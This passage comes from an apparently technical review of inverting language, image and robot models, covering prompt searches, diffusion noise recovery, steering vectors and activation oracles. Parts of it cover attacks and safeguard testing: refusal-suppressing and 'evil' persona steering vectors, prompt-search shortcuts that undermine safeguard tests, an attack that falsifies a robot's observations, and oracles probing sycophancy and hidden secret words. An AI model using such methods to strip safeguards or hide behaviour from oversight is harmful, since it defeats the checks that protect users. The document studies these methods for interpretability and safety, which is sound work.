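The method of Cheng and colleagues also gives a statistical guarantee. If we divide the output range into ten levels, about 530 random requests are enough to be 95 per cent confident of having seen every level that each request has at least a 1 per cent chance of producing. A rarer request, or one that the experimenter's template cannot generate, may still produce a level that never appeared, so they state that the guarantee does not apply to other distributions of inputs.

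### Training a model to write the prompts

Searching separately for every target is slow, so some groups train a second model to write the prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained one to write prompts that produce an exact string of text. They ran Llama-3.1 8B on a million passages of web text, saved its greedy continuations, and trained the prompt writer to predict each passage from its continuation. They then tested it on 4,096 other continuations. Each had at least one working prompt, the passage that had produced it.

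At this stage, the prompts were usually on the right subject but didn't make the target very probable. Li and colleagues improved them by sampling several prompts for each target and training the prompt-writing model to produce more like the ones that gave the target a higher probability. The target's average log-probability rose from −1.23 to −0.92, though this doesn't measure how often the model reproduced the target exactly.

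As the writer improved, its prompts became less varied. In some runs, it produced mostly prompts that consisted of "repeat after me" followed by the target text. Li and colleagues therefore trained further versions with a penalty for prompts like the earlier ones. These versions produced other kinds of prompts, such as a list of topics that leads naturally to the target. For a phrase about an inexhaustible source of magic, one prompt introduced a quotation from J. K. Rowling and stopped just before the phrase. Taking the best of several prompts from all versions gave a score of −0.53, compared with −0.62 for the version that produced mostly "repeat after me" prompts.

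Other prompt writers are trained to elicit a correct answer instead of a chosen string. *PRL* (2025) and *RLPE* (2026) use reinforcement learning to reward the writer when a fixed model does well on a task using the writer's prompt. The writer in *RLPE* receives some of the fixed model's earlier answers and their scores, and doesn't need access to that model's weights. A good score shows that some prompt leads to an acceptable answer. Since many different answers may be acceptable, the score doesn't show whether any particular text has a preimage.

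These systems can also take a shortcut similar to "repeat after me". If the prompt writer is given the question, it may work out the answer and include it in the prompt. *GPS* (2025) uses another model as a judge to detect and discourage such prompts. The same shortcut can make a success uninformative when researchers use prompt searches to test safeguards.

### Asking for a copy

For many short texts, asking the model to repeat the text gives a preimage without any search. This works if the model copies the text exactly and adds nothing, so a reply that begins with "Certainly!" is a different output.

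Li and colleagues' result suggests that Llama-3.1 8B, a 2024 model, copies short strings well enough for training to settle on this strategy. The evidence is only indirect because they don't report how often copying failed. Small error rates matter for long texts. A model that copies each token correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would reproduce 1,000 tokens without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent if it copied each token correctly 99.99 per cent of the time. For any particular text and model, though, a single run with greedy decoding shows whether the request works.

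A successful copy proves that the text has a preimage. But as Jiang and Haghtalab point out, someone who uses this method has to know the text already, so it can't reveal private information that they don't have. For example, someone who wants to know a colleague's six-digit door code can ask a model to repeat 482913. The model will probably do so, but it would repeat any other six-digit code just as readily, so its reply doesn't show whether the code is right.

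### Looking for a prompt shorter than the text

A prompt much shorter than its output can be more informative, because it is too short to contain the whole text. By the counting argument, GPT-2 prompts of up to ten tokens can produce at most about one in 10¹⁸⁸ of all 50-token texts under greedy decoding. If a short prompt produces a chosen 50-token text, that text must be special in some way to the model.

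When a short prompt makes a model output a chosen text, the text may be easy to generate, like the numbers from 1 to 25, or the model may have learned it during training. Some researchers therefore use short prompts as a test of memorisation. Finding such a prompt is still difficult, because the prompt must be too short to include the text for the model to copy, and there may be no such prompt.

An input and its output have to be compared by information as well as by number of positions. Kuratov and colleagues produced more than a thousand tokens from a single vector, which occupied one position but could hold more bits than the text contained. This also worked with random words, which shows that a short list of vectors cannot be compared with a short list of tokens by length alone.

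### How to read a failed search

A successful search proves that a preimage exists in the space searched. Finding an input vector that produces the chosen output doesn't prove that any prompt does. Even if a token sequence produces the output, typing the same text may not, because the tokenizer may split it into different tokens. The proof applies only to the model, decoding method and surrounding text used in the test.

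A failed search shows only that one method, with a given amount of computing, didn't find an input. In their number-sequence experiment, Hu and colleagues knew that the hidden instruction to love an animal was a solution, but seven of the methods never named the animal. Someone who had seen only those seven might have concluded that no readable prompt explained the numbers.

The best of these seven methods found prompts with an average loss of 0.452, somewhat lower than the loss with an empty prompt but much higher than with the original prompt. The prompts it found were gibberish.

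The successful approach was to ask the model to put its vectors into words instead of rounding them to the nearest tokens. An earlier method that did this named the animal in 17 of 20 runs, even before Hu and colleagues refined it. Lack of computing power does not explain the failures, since six of the seven unsuccessful methods had at least as much as the refined version (the seventh relied on queries to a commercial model). Results also depended on the problem, since several of the methods that had failed found prompts related to the hidden instruction when it was plainly visible in the replies.

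We can learn more from a failed search if we first test the search on targets with known prompts, as Li and colleagues did. Suppose we initially think a target has an even chance of having a working prompt. If the search finds prompts for 97 per cent of the known cases but fails on this target, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. If it finds prompts for only 5 per cent of the known cases, the chance remains about 49 per cent, so we learn almost nothing from the failure.

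This calculation assumes that a prompt for the new target, if one exists, would be as easy to find as the prompts in the known cases. This assumption may well be false if the known cases are ordinary passages and their continuations, and the target is something the developer trained the model not to produce.

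## Image generators and robot controllers

Searching for a prompt is hard partly because tokens are discrete and cannot be changed by small amounts. Image generators avoid this difficulty because anyone running the model can adjust each number in the starting noise by any amount. For a fixed text description, the generator is a map from noise to pictures. Whether every picture has a preimage under this map depends on the generator's design.

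| Design | Does every output have a preimage? | Is it unique? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising flow | Yes | Yes | Run the layers backwards |
| Adversarial network | No | Not guaranteed | Search with gradients |
| Diffusion, exact equation | Yes, if the velocity is well behaved | Yes | Run time backwards |
| Diffusion, finite steps | Yes, if the network's output is bounded | Guaranteed only for small steps | Solve each step for its input |

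For flows and diffusion, "output" means any array of real numbers the same size as the noise.

### Normalising flows

A normalising flow consists entirely of layers that have an exact inverse. A common kind, the affine coupling block, splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. It leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with

x₂ · s(x₁) + t(x₁),

where s and t are networks and s is never zero. Since the output still contains x₁, we can recompute s and t, subtract t and divide by s. The whole map is therefore one-to-one and onto.

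*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol et al., 2020) shows that this inverse can fail on a computer. In one example, each block multiplies x₂ by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After ten blocks, the inputs 1 and 2 have both become about 0.137 and differ by only 10⁻¹⁰. Single-precision numbers near 0.137 are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer will usually store the same number for both. Inverting each block also multiplies any rounding error by ten.

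They also tested Glow, a flow trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, by converting images to noise and back. CIFAR-10 photographs came back almost unchanged, but the calculation gave infinite errors for 37 per cent of texture photographs and for every image made of random pixels. A Residual Flow, whose layers limit how much the inverse can magnify an error, gave no infinite errors. It was less accurate than Glow where Glow worked, and its average error on CIFAR-10 was about 460 times as large.

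These failures can occur in generated images as well as with unfamiliar inputs. An affine flow trained on faces produced undefined pixel values in some of the pictures it generated from ordinary noise.

### Adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, which learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The generator's input usually contains far fewer numbers than the picture it produces. For example, it might turn 512 numbers into a 256×256 colour picture, which contains 196,608 numbers.

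A generator with 512 inputs and 196,608 outputs can reach only a set of zero volume in its output space, provided it is Lipschitz on any bounded range of inputs, as ordinary networks are. Suppose we divide such a range into small cubes. Halving their width multiplies the number of cubes by 2⁵¹², but divides the maximum volume that each cube's outputs can occupy by about 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸. The upper bound on the total volume therefore shrinks to zero as the cubes get smaller.

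In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau and colleagues (2019) compared the objects in photographs of churches with those in pictures from a GAN trained on such photographs, and found that the GAN left out people, cars and fences. These gaps are larger than zero volume alone would imply, because a set of zero volume could still pass close to every realistic picture. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, notes that GANs tend to omit whole classes of object instead of drawing them badly.

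Inverting a generator exactly is NP-hard in general, so Bau and colleagues tried an easier search on individual photographs. They looked for an internal state, rather than noise, from which the later layers would produce the photograph. Every picture that comes from some noise also comes from some internal state, so if this search cannot reproduce a person or a fence, that is stronger evidence that no noise would, though not proof.

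### Diffusion as an exact equation

A diffusion model turns noise into a picture gradually. In the deterministic version, the array x follows the equation

dx/dt = v(x, t)

from noise at t = 0 to a picture at t = 1, and a trained network supplies the velocity v. Bourriez, Vérine and Genovesio (2026), in *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion*, state that the exact equation gives a one-to-one correspondence between noise and images.

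The standard proof assumes that v is Lipschitz in x with some constant L, and continuous in t. The distance between two paths can then grow or shrink by a factor of at most e^L over the whole run, so paths that start apart never meet. We can also solve the equation backwards from any endpoint, so every output has a starting noise. That noise is unique, but a computer may not be able to identify it. If L is 20, two noise arrays 1 apart could lead to outputs only 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart.

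### Diffusion in finite steps

In practice, a solver repeatedly replaces x with x + h·v(x, t), where h is the step size. These steps can map two inputs to the same output even when the exact equation maps them to different outputs.

For example, suppose v(x) = −3x/√(x² + 1). A single step of length 1 is the map x − 3x/√(x² + 1) from the earlier one-coordinate example, where three inputs give the output 1. Solving the equation exactly never merges two inputs. If we instead take four steps of length ¼, each step has slope at least ¼ everywhere, so no step merges inputs either.

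In general, a step is one-to-one and onto whenever hL is less than 1. The input that gives y must solve x = y − h·v(x, t). The right-hand side moves any two points closer together, so applying it repeatedly leads to exactly one solution. With larger steps, some y may have no input at all. For example, if v(x) = −x, a single step of length 1 sends every input to zero.

Jiang and Haghtalab give a separate argument that works for steps of any length, provided the length of the velocity never exceeds some bound B. A step of length h then adds a vector of length at most hB, so the fixed-point argument for Pre-LayerNorm layers applies again, and every target has an input within hB of it. Repeating this for each earlier step leads back to the starting noise. Since the step lengths add up to 1, that noise lies within B of the target. The argument does not show that the noise is unique.

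### Which normalisation bounds the velocity

Jiang and Haghtalab justify the bound by saying that the velocity network typically begins with a normalisation, but the two most common designs do not. The U-Net, a convolutional network, begins with a convolution, and the diffusion transformer begins with a linear layer. Skip connections then carry unnormalised values past the normalisations inside the network.

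The conclusion holds for both standard designs, though for a different reason. Both normalise just before their last convolution or linear layer. In the transformer, the scale and shift at this point depend on the time and the description but not on x. The output for a given description therefore stays within a fixed ball. Guidance combines the outputs with and without the description, so its result is bounded too.

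Many models predict something other than a velocity, such as the noise in x or the finished picture. Bourriez and colleagues write each step in this wider class as a·x + b·F(x), where F(x) is the network's prediction. If F is bounded and a is not zero, we can divide by a and use the same argument. However, the starting noise then lies near a rescaled copy of the target.

The argument fails when a is zero. This can happen at the last step of a model that predicts the finished picture, because that step returns the prediction itself. If the prediction is bounded, outputs beyond the bound have no preimage. EDM, one of the designs that Bourriez and colleagues use, avoids this problem by adding a multiple of x to the network's raw output to form its prediction.

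### Noise that sampling would never draw

Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, runs its diffusion steps on a latent, a compressed version of the picture with 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. Bourriez and colleagues note that the length of Gaussian noise in d dimensions is almost always close to √d. For this latent, √d is 128, and practically every draw has a length between 125 and 131.

The fixed-point theorem doesn't guarantee that the required noise is typical in this sense. For a model that predicts velocities, the theorem shows only that the noise lies within distance B of the target latent. The model has to map noise of length 128 to latents that point in unrelated directions, so B must be at least about 128. A ball of that radius around the target latent contains noise of many different lengths.

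If a target requires noise of length 140, about 9 per cent longer than usual, the chance that a random draw is at least that long is below one in 10⁶². The target has a preimage, but random sampling would practically never produce it or anything else that requires noise that long.

Noise can also have the right length and still be atypical. An array with a 1 in every position has length exactly 128 but looks nothing like random noise. The array of zeros has the highest probability density, yet random draws almost never come near it. For this reason, *StressDream* (2026), which adjusts the noise given to video models used for testing robots, searches only typical noise. Outside that set, people in the videos became blurry or turned into vehicles. *InvAD* (2025) instead starts with an image, recovers the noise behind it, and flags the image as anomalous if the noise is unusual.

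Someone using a hosted service may not control the noise. If the service accepts only a 32-bit seed, each description can produce at most about 4.3 billion pictures.

### From latents to pixels

Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that the model can produce any output image from some noise. For a model that works on a latent, their argument covers only the latent. A decoder then turns the latent's 16,384 numbers into a 512×512 colour picture with 786,432 pixel values. The decoder cannot be onto, for the same reason that a GAN with a small input can't be.

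The limit also holds in finite precision. There are 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ possible latents at 16 bits per number and 2⁶²⁹¹⁴⁵⁶ possible pictures at 8 bits per pixel value, so the decoder can output at most about one picture in 10¹⁸¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. Almost all the others look like static. The decoder may come very close to any ordinary photograph, but it is not guaranteed to reproduce a given one exactly. Models that run diffusion directly on pixels do not have this limit.

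### Recovering the noise behind an image

Image-editing methods often recover the noise from which a model would generate a photograph, then use that noise with a changed description to generate a new picture. Recovering the noise requires reversing each generation step, but the velocity needed to reverse a step depends on the point being recovered.

The simplest method uses the velocity at the known point instead. In the one-coordinate example, a step of length ¼ takes 2 to 1.329. Stepping back from 1.329 with the velocity at 1.329 gives 1.929. Stepping back from 1.329 again, now with the velocity at 1.929, gives 1.995, and another repetition gives 1.9997. This is fixed-point iteration, and it works here because hL is ¾.

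Researchers usually test such methods by regenerating the picture from the recovered noise and comparing it with the original. They measure the match by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A PSNR of 20 means a typical error of 10 per cent of the full brightness range, and a PSNR of 40 means 1 per cent.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion*, avoid iterating by estimating the unknown point from the finished picture, which they already have, and the network's error at the previous step. Kim, Yoon and Hong (2026), in *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness*, still iterate, but pull each iteration towards a point that continues the path in a straight line, and weaken the pull as the iterations go on. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, study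 the simplest method on pictures whose original noise they know.

| Source | Model | Method | PSNR | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | Simplest method | 19.5 | 10.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | Plain fixed-point iteration | 15.1 | 17.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | Iteration with a straight-line pull | 28.3 | 3.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Simplest method | 29.7 | 3.3% |
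| Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Estimated fixed point | 31.7 | 2.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | Simplest method | 31.2 | 2.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | Estimated fixed point | 33.5 | 2.1% |
| Staniszewski and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | Simplest method | 27.6 | 4.2% |

The figures can be compared within each study but not between studies. In Kim and colleagues' test, a more accurate solver called FireFlow reached 27.0 on FLUX.1-dev with 83 steps in each direction. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) reports 33.7 on a FLUX model with only 16 steps, and 38.2 with 32. Different test images or scoring methods could explain the gap.

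In the test by Kim and colleagues, plain iteration did worse than the simplest method, partly because it took far fewer, longer steps for the same amount of computing. It also tended to overshoot, and without a damping correction, successive changes pointed in opposing directions about 97 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues also looked for several solutions to the same step. On FLUX.1-dev, they started the iteration from 16 random points, about 362 apart on average. After 15 repetitions, each point satisfied the equation to within about 0.16, but the points were still about 7 apart. Kim and colleagues interpret these points as distinct approximate solutions, but don't claim that the exact equation has more than one solution. The step may map several inputs to the same output, or it may have a single exact solution and compress some directions by a factor of 20 or more. The original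 noise would be about equally hard to recover in either case.

A good reconstruction of an image doesn't show that the recovered noise matches the original noise. On Stable Diffusion XL, Staniszewski and colleagues found that the recovered and original noise differed by an average of 0.26 to 0.30 per coordinate, compared with about 1.13 for two unrelated noise arrays. The recovered noise was also less varied where the picture was smooth, such as in a plain sky. They traced most of this error to the first few steps of the inversion.

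Replacing the first 4 per cent of those steps with fresh random noise made the result look much more like Gaussian noise and lowered the PSNR only from 27.6 to 25.7. Because the added noise differs between runs, many different starting arrays must lead to nearly the same picture.

These errors make it harder to tell whether unusual images require unusual noise. Bourriez and colleagues recovered strongly patterned noise from blurry microscope images and sketches. But the patterns largely disappeared when they used a model trained to predict the finished picture instead of the noise, so the images alone cannot have caused the patterns.

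### Robot controllers

A robot controller turns observations into actions. In the design that Jiang and Haghtalab study, a transformer receives the observations and its own earlier actions in the order a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, ..., aₜ, where aₜ is the latest observation. Its output at the last position is the next action, bₜ. They prove that someone who can choose every observation vector freely can produce any sequence of action vectors.

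The proof chooses one observation at a time. The first action depends only on a₁, so the single-pass theorem gives an a₁ that produces the desired b₁. When we choose a later aₜ, the earlier observations are already chosen, so everything before the last position is fixed. The earlier positions influence the last one through attention, but only by a bounded amount. Each layer is therefore onto as a map of the last vector alone, and some aₜ produces the desired bₜ.

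For example, let n(x) = x/√(x² + 1), and suppose the first action is b₁ = a₁ − 3n(a₁) and the second is b₂ = a₂ − 3n(a₂) + n(b₁). To get the actions 1 and 5, we can choose a₁ = 3.91, which gives b₁ = 1. This adds n(1) = 0.71 to the second action, so a₂ − 3n(a₂) has to equal 4.29, and a₂ = 7.26 works.

The generator that appends its raw output vectors to its input loses surjectivity because it computes the second output at the position that holds the first. The robot controller instead computes each later action at the position of a new observation, which it receives after the previous action. Like the single-pass theorem, the result holds for all finite weights.

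Jiang and Haghtalab suggest that a video clip played to the robot could supply the required observations. The theorem does not show this, because it assumes that the observations can be arbitrary vectors. Their example controller makes a humanoid robot walk. Its observations are measurements of the robot's own joints and motion, not camera images, so an attacker would have to falsify those measurements. If there are fewer measurements than coordinates in the observation vector, the measurements can produce only a zero-volume set of observation vectors.

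In a controller with a camera, pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a continuous image encoder can produce only a bounded set of vectors. The actions are then bounded too, and some action vectors have no preimage among real images. The number of pixels does not cause this limit, since a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, far more than a typical observation vector has coordinates.

This may not protect the robot, because dangerous movements do not require extreme vectors. A robot with 20 joints needs only 20 numbers for each command, and many vectors could give the same command. Researchers would have to search among images that the camera could record to find out whether any can cause a particular movement. An attacker would also have to show the right image at each step, while the robot's movement keeps changing the camera's view.

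## What inversion can show about how a model works

Researchers often study what a language model's internal states contain by training a probe, a small model that reads one fact from a state, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Injectivity limits what a successful probe can show about the language model. If different prompts always produce different states, a state determines its prompt and therefore every property of the prompt. A sufficiently powerful probe could in principle recover the tense, the number of vowels or the forty-third letter, even from a model with random weights.

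A model may use none of the information that can be recovered from its hidden states. Suppose a state has two coordinates, x and y, and the later layers compute the output from x alone. A probe can recover y perfectly, yet changing y never changes the output. Recovering y shows that the state contains this information, but to show that the model uses it, we have to change y and see whether the output changes.

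This gap also appears in practice, for example in activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the states and an oracle being able to name it. According to a blog post about this work, some fine-tuned oracles failed to name a particular concept that a linear probe could still find inside them. Disabling some of the oracle's middle and later layers restored the correct answer.

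### Steered states that no prompt produces

Changing an internal state tests whether the model uses it, but the model may never reach the changed state by itself. Mishra and colleagues prove that this is almost surely true of activation steering, which adds the same vector to the states at every position.

If the operator adds a random vector at a single layer, the steered state at that layer is the ordinary state plus the vector, because other positions influence a layer only through the layers below it. A random vector can move the state anywhere in the space, so the steered state almost surely falls outside the zero-volume set of states that prompts produce. Mishra and colleagues use a more general argument, based on the analytic functions from the injectivity proof.

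Operators usually compute the vector from the model itself by averaging the states for one set of prompts and subtracting the average for a contrasting set. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding such a vector to a prompt's state also almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces, provided that each set contains at least two prompts. The earlier three-token model shows why one prompt in each set is not enough. Prompts a and b have the states (0, 2) and (6, 0), so the vector from a to b is (6, −2). Adding it to a's state cancels that state and leaves exactly b's. With more prompts in each set, the averages no longer cancel in this way.

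An operator could also choose a vector specifically to turn one prompt's state into another's. Mishra and colleagues prove that the two sequences of states then almost surely differ at the next position, provided the operator keeps using the same vector. An operator who could pick a new vector at each position could copy in the other prompt's states.

The experiment used three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, and two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts per vector. SipIt, which recovers a prompt one token at a time, recovered the prompt from every unsteered state. It failed at the first token on every steered state because no token in the vocabulary produced a matching state. The result was the same with a model rounded to four bits.

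Like the earlier counting argument, the theorem rules out only exact matches. In exact arithmetic, adding a vector a billionth as long as the state would also produce a state that no prompt can reach, though the model's output would almost certainly stay the same. The distances in the experiment are more informative, since even the closest token's state was far from the steered one. But the first position has only one candidate state per token, and a longer prompt might come much closer at a later position. Mishra and colleagues leave such near matches to future work.

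They also found that choosing the closest token at each position usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. They take this as a sign that steering causes shifts that no other prompt can reproduce. A simpler explanation is that a steering vector, like random noise, rarely points towards any particular token's state in a space with many dimensions.

A prompt may produce the same behaviour as a state that no prompt can produce. In the three-token model, no one-token prompt produces the state (7, 0), but that state makes the model output b, as the prompt b does. Mishra and colleagues write that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, which goes beyond what they prove. In their own comparison, some prompts produced similar behaviour while moving the internal states further from the steered ones. They accept that prompting and steering may reach similar results by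 different means.

They are right about the narrower claim that an operator's success with steering is not evidence that a user could do the same with a prompt. In their tests, one model that its developers had trained to resist manipulation withstood a simple prompting method but not steering. A steering experiment shows that a direction can affect the output, but not that the model's activations move along that direction in ordinary use.

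### How any algorithm can fit any network

Causal abstraction tests what a model uses more systematically. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might implement, then looks for the parts of the network's states that hold the algorithm's variables. To test a candidate, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies the part thought to hold a variable from one run into the other. If the match is right, the network's output should be the same as the algorithm's output when that variable is swapped in the same way.

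A variable may be spread over many coordinates, so researchers apply an invertible map that rewrites the state in new coordinates, swap some of those, and map the result back. They usually use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any invertible map is allowed, then under certain assumptions any algorithm matches any network that solves the same task.

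Suppose a network receives two bits, p and q, and outputs 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. Two algorithms could compute this output. Algorithm A works out whether the bits are equal and passes the result on, while algorithm B stores p and later compares it with q. If the network has a different state for each of the four inputs, we can match it to both algorithms.

| Algorithm | How the map rewrites a state | What we copy from (0, 0) into (1, 1) | Resulting input | Output |
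|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the bits are equal, and p | "Equal" | (1, 1) | 1 |
| B | p and q | p = 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |

Algorithm A predicts that the output will stay at 1 after the swap, while algorithm B predicts that it will change to 0. Each prediction is correct under its own map. The maps depend only on which state belongs to which input, so the test doesn't show how the network compares the bits.

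The general theorem uses two properties that earlier proofs and experiments support. The network must be injective at every layer, so that the map can identify the input from the state and compute the value of the algorithm's variable. At each layer, every output must also be reachable from some setting of the states, so that the map can return a state that produces whatever the algorithm predicts after a swap. Together, these properties in effect let the map compute the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues also assume that the inputs are countable and that the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

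Proving that such a map exists does not mean anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the two names appear in the pattern ABAB or ABBA, then chooses the remaining name.

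Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights, even though those models cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model didn't start to get the answers right until around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success followed the model's accuracy more closely.

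Despite the perfect matches, the learned map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers using causal abstraction should pay more attention to whether a map generalises. They also conclude that the method needs an assumption about how models encode information, such as that the encoding is linear. They find the linear assumption intuitively attractive here but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may perform part of the computation attributed to the model. A match is more convincing if it holds for new names and the same kind of map fails on a random network.

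### Reading a state through similar inputs

Researchers use a probe to test whether a model's state encodes something they have chosen in advance. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) instead look for all the inputs that produce nearly the same state and examine what those inputs have in common. If the inputs all have John as their subject but otherwise differ, the state encodes that the subject is John.

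Exact preimages would be useless for this purpose. In an injective model, each state has only one, the original prompt. Huang and colleagues therefore define the ε-preimage of a state z as the set of inputs x for which

D(f(x), z) ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the state that x produces, D measures distance, and the researcher chooses ε. To find members of this set, they train a decoder to write inputs from states and add some randomness so that its guesses vary. They then run each guess through the original model and check the distance. This check removes wrong guesses, but the decoder may still miss whole groups of inputs. In one of their case studies they listed the inputs exhaustively to check for such omissions.

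Their clearest example is a small transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because v occurs eight times before the bar. Huang and colleagues examined an input with three g's. After the first attention layer, the state at the letter g clearly encoded the letter but only roughly the count, and some inputs with four g's were closer to the original than others with three. After the next feed-forward network, only inputs with three g's remained within ε. After the second attention layer copied the result to the colon, inputs with three c's or three m's were just as close, so the state still encoded the count but had mostly lost the letter.

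The result of such a reading depends on ε. The state seems to encode everything when ε is so small that only the original input remains, and nothing when ε is very large. Huang and colleagues adjusted ε until the inputs shared a recognisable property, which gives researchers some freedom to find what they expect.

Later layers can also depend on a small distance between states. Before the feed-forward network, the states for three and four g's were barely distinguishable at the chosen ε, but the network must have used the difference between them because it had no other source for the count. An ε-preimage can therefore leave out information that the model later uses.

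The readings are therefore best treated as hypotheses for causal tests. Huang and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads with those from an input that differed by one letter. Replacing the output at either of the two points on the proposed path accounted for the whole change in the answer. They also applied the method to GPT-2 Small on a name-completion task like the one Sutter and colleagues used. Its readings agreed with earlier work that identified the roles of 26 attention heads.

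### Descriptions that may only restate the input

Other methods use a second language model, the verbaliser, to describe a state directly in English or answer a question about it. Since a state can identify its prompt, the verbaliser may answer correctly by reconstructing the prompt and reasoning from that text. The answer would then reveal nothing about the original model that a reader could not have worked out from the prompt.

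Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this explanation. One method they examined, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains a verbaliser to answer questions from all the states in a layer. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. For comparison, they gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B, together with either the original prompt or a prompt that a separate inverter had reconstructed from the states.

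| Question | Verbaliser, from states | Ordinary model, from the prompt | Ordinary model, from the reconstructed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Food's country of origin | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Athlete's position | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Product's company | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Star's constellation | 41% | 43% | 42% |

The verbaliser did better only on the questions about athletes. Even that comparison may favour it, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and ordinary models often take longer to answer. The results show that we cannot use these questions to test whether the verbaliser did more than reconstruct the prompt, though they do not prove that it reconstructed the prompt.

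Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, with the foods and other attributes also made up. A verbaliser that had not seen these facts scored zero on all six attributes. Injectivity ensures that the state identifies the name in the prompt, but not that it contains what the model has learned about that person. The model may look up the favourite food only when someone asks for it.

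In the reverse experiment, the verbaliser had learned the invented facts but the model under study had not, so there were no such facts to extract from the model. The verbaliser still gave the "correct" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time. Guessing could explain part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. The rest probably came from what the verbaliser itself had learned.

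### Tests with the same text and different states

A test can rule out reconstruction of nearby text as the explanation for an oracle's answers by keeping that text the same while the states differ. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave Qwen3-32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number. They collected 54 fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur in the model's reasoning about either version. They gave an activation oracle the states at these fragments and asked whether information was missing. For 53 of the 54 fragments, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions.

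The oracle may have ignored a difference between the states, or the states for such short fragments may have contained little readable information about the missing number. Training a probe on the same states could help distinguish these explanations. The conference version of this work calls the reconstruction problem "text inversion" and adds that an oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. In one test, oracles that received no states sometimes gave fuller answers about politically censored topics than oracles that received them.

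Some results were more favourable. When Jakkli and colleagues steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some failures came from poor calibration. They asked an oracle whether a model was being sycophantic (adjusting its answer to please the user). The oracle tended to answer "no" every time and was right only half the time. But in 83 per cent of pairs, it gave "yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic answer than for the ordinary one, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

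This explanation is incomplete. Jakkli and colleagues had reported only 60 per cent on the same kind of ranking score for their own sycophancy test. A bias towards "no" doesn't lower that score, so something else about the two tests must differ.

Bauer and colleagues also found that agreement between repeated answers is a useful sign of reliability. When an oracle had to name a secret word, it was right 46.6 per cent of the time. Accepting a word only when at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3 per cent, but meant discarding about four fifths of the cases.

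*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides the best evidence that verbalisers can reveal more than the input. Its experiments use copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. A verbaliser trained only on the original model received states from three of these copies, all processing the same text, and gave three different answers. Since the text and the verbaliser's own knowledge were the same each time, the states must have contained something about the fine-tuning.

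### Descriptions that identify a state without explaining it

The verbaliser in that experiment was half of a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models trained together (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The verbaliser describes a state in words, and a reconstructor tries to recover the state from the description. Both are trained to bring the recovered state closer to the original. The reconstructions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation between states.

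A description could score well by copying the prompt, because anyone who has the prompt can recompute the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote the prompt. For many states, a description could not copy the whole prompt, because descriptions had fewer than 500 tokens and prompts could be longer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that more training could make copying worse.

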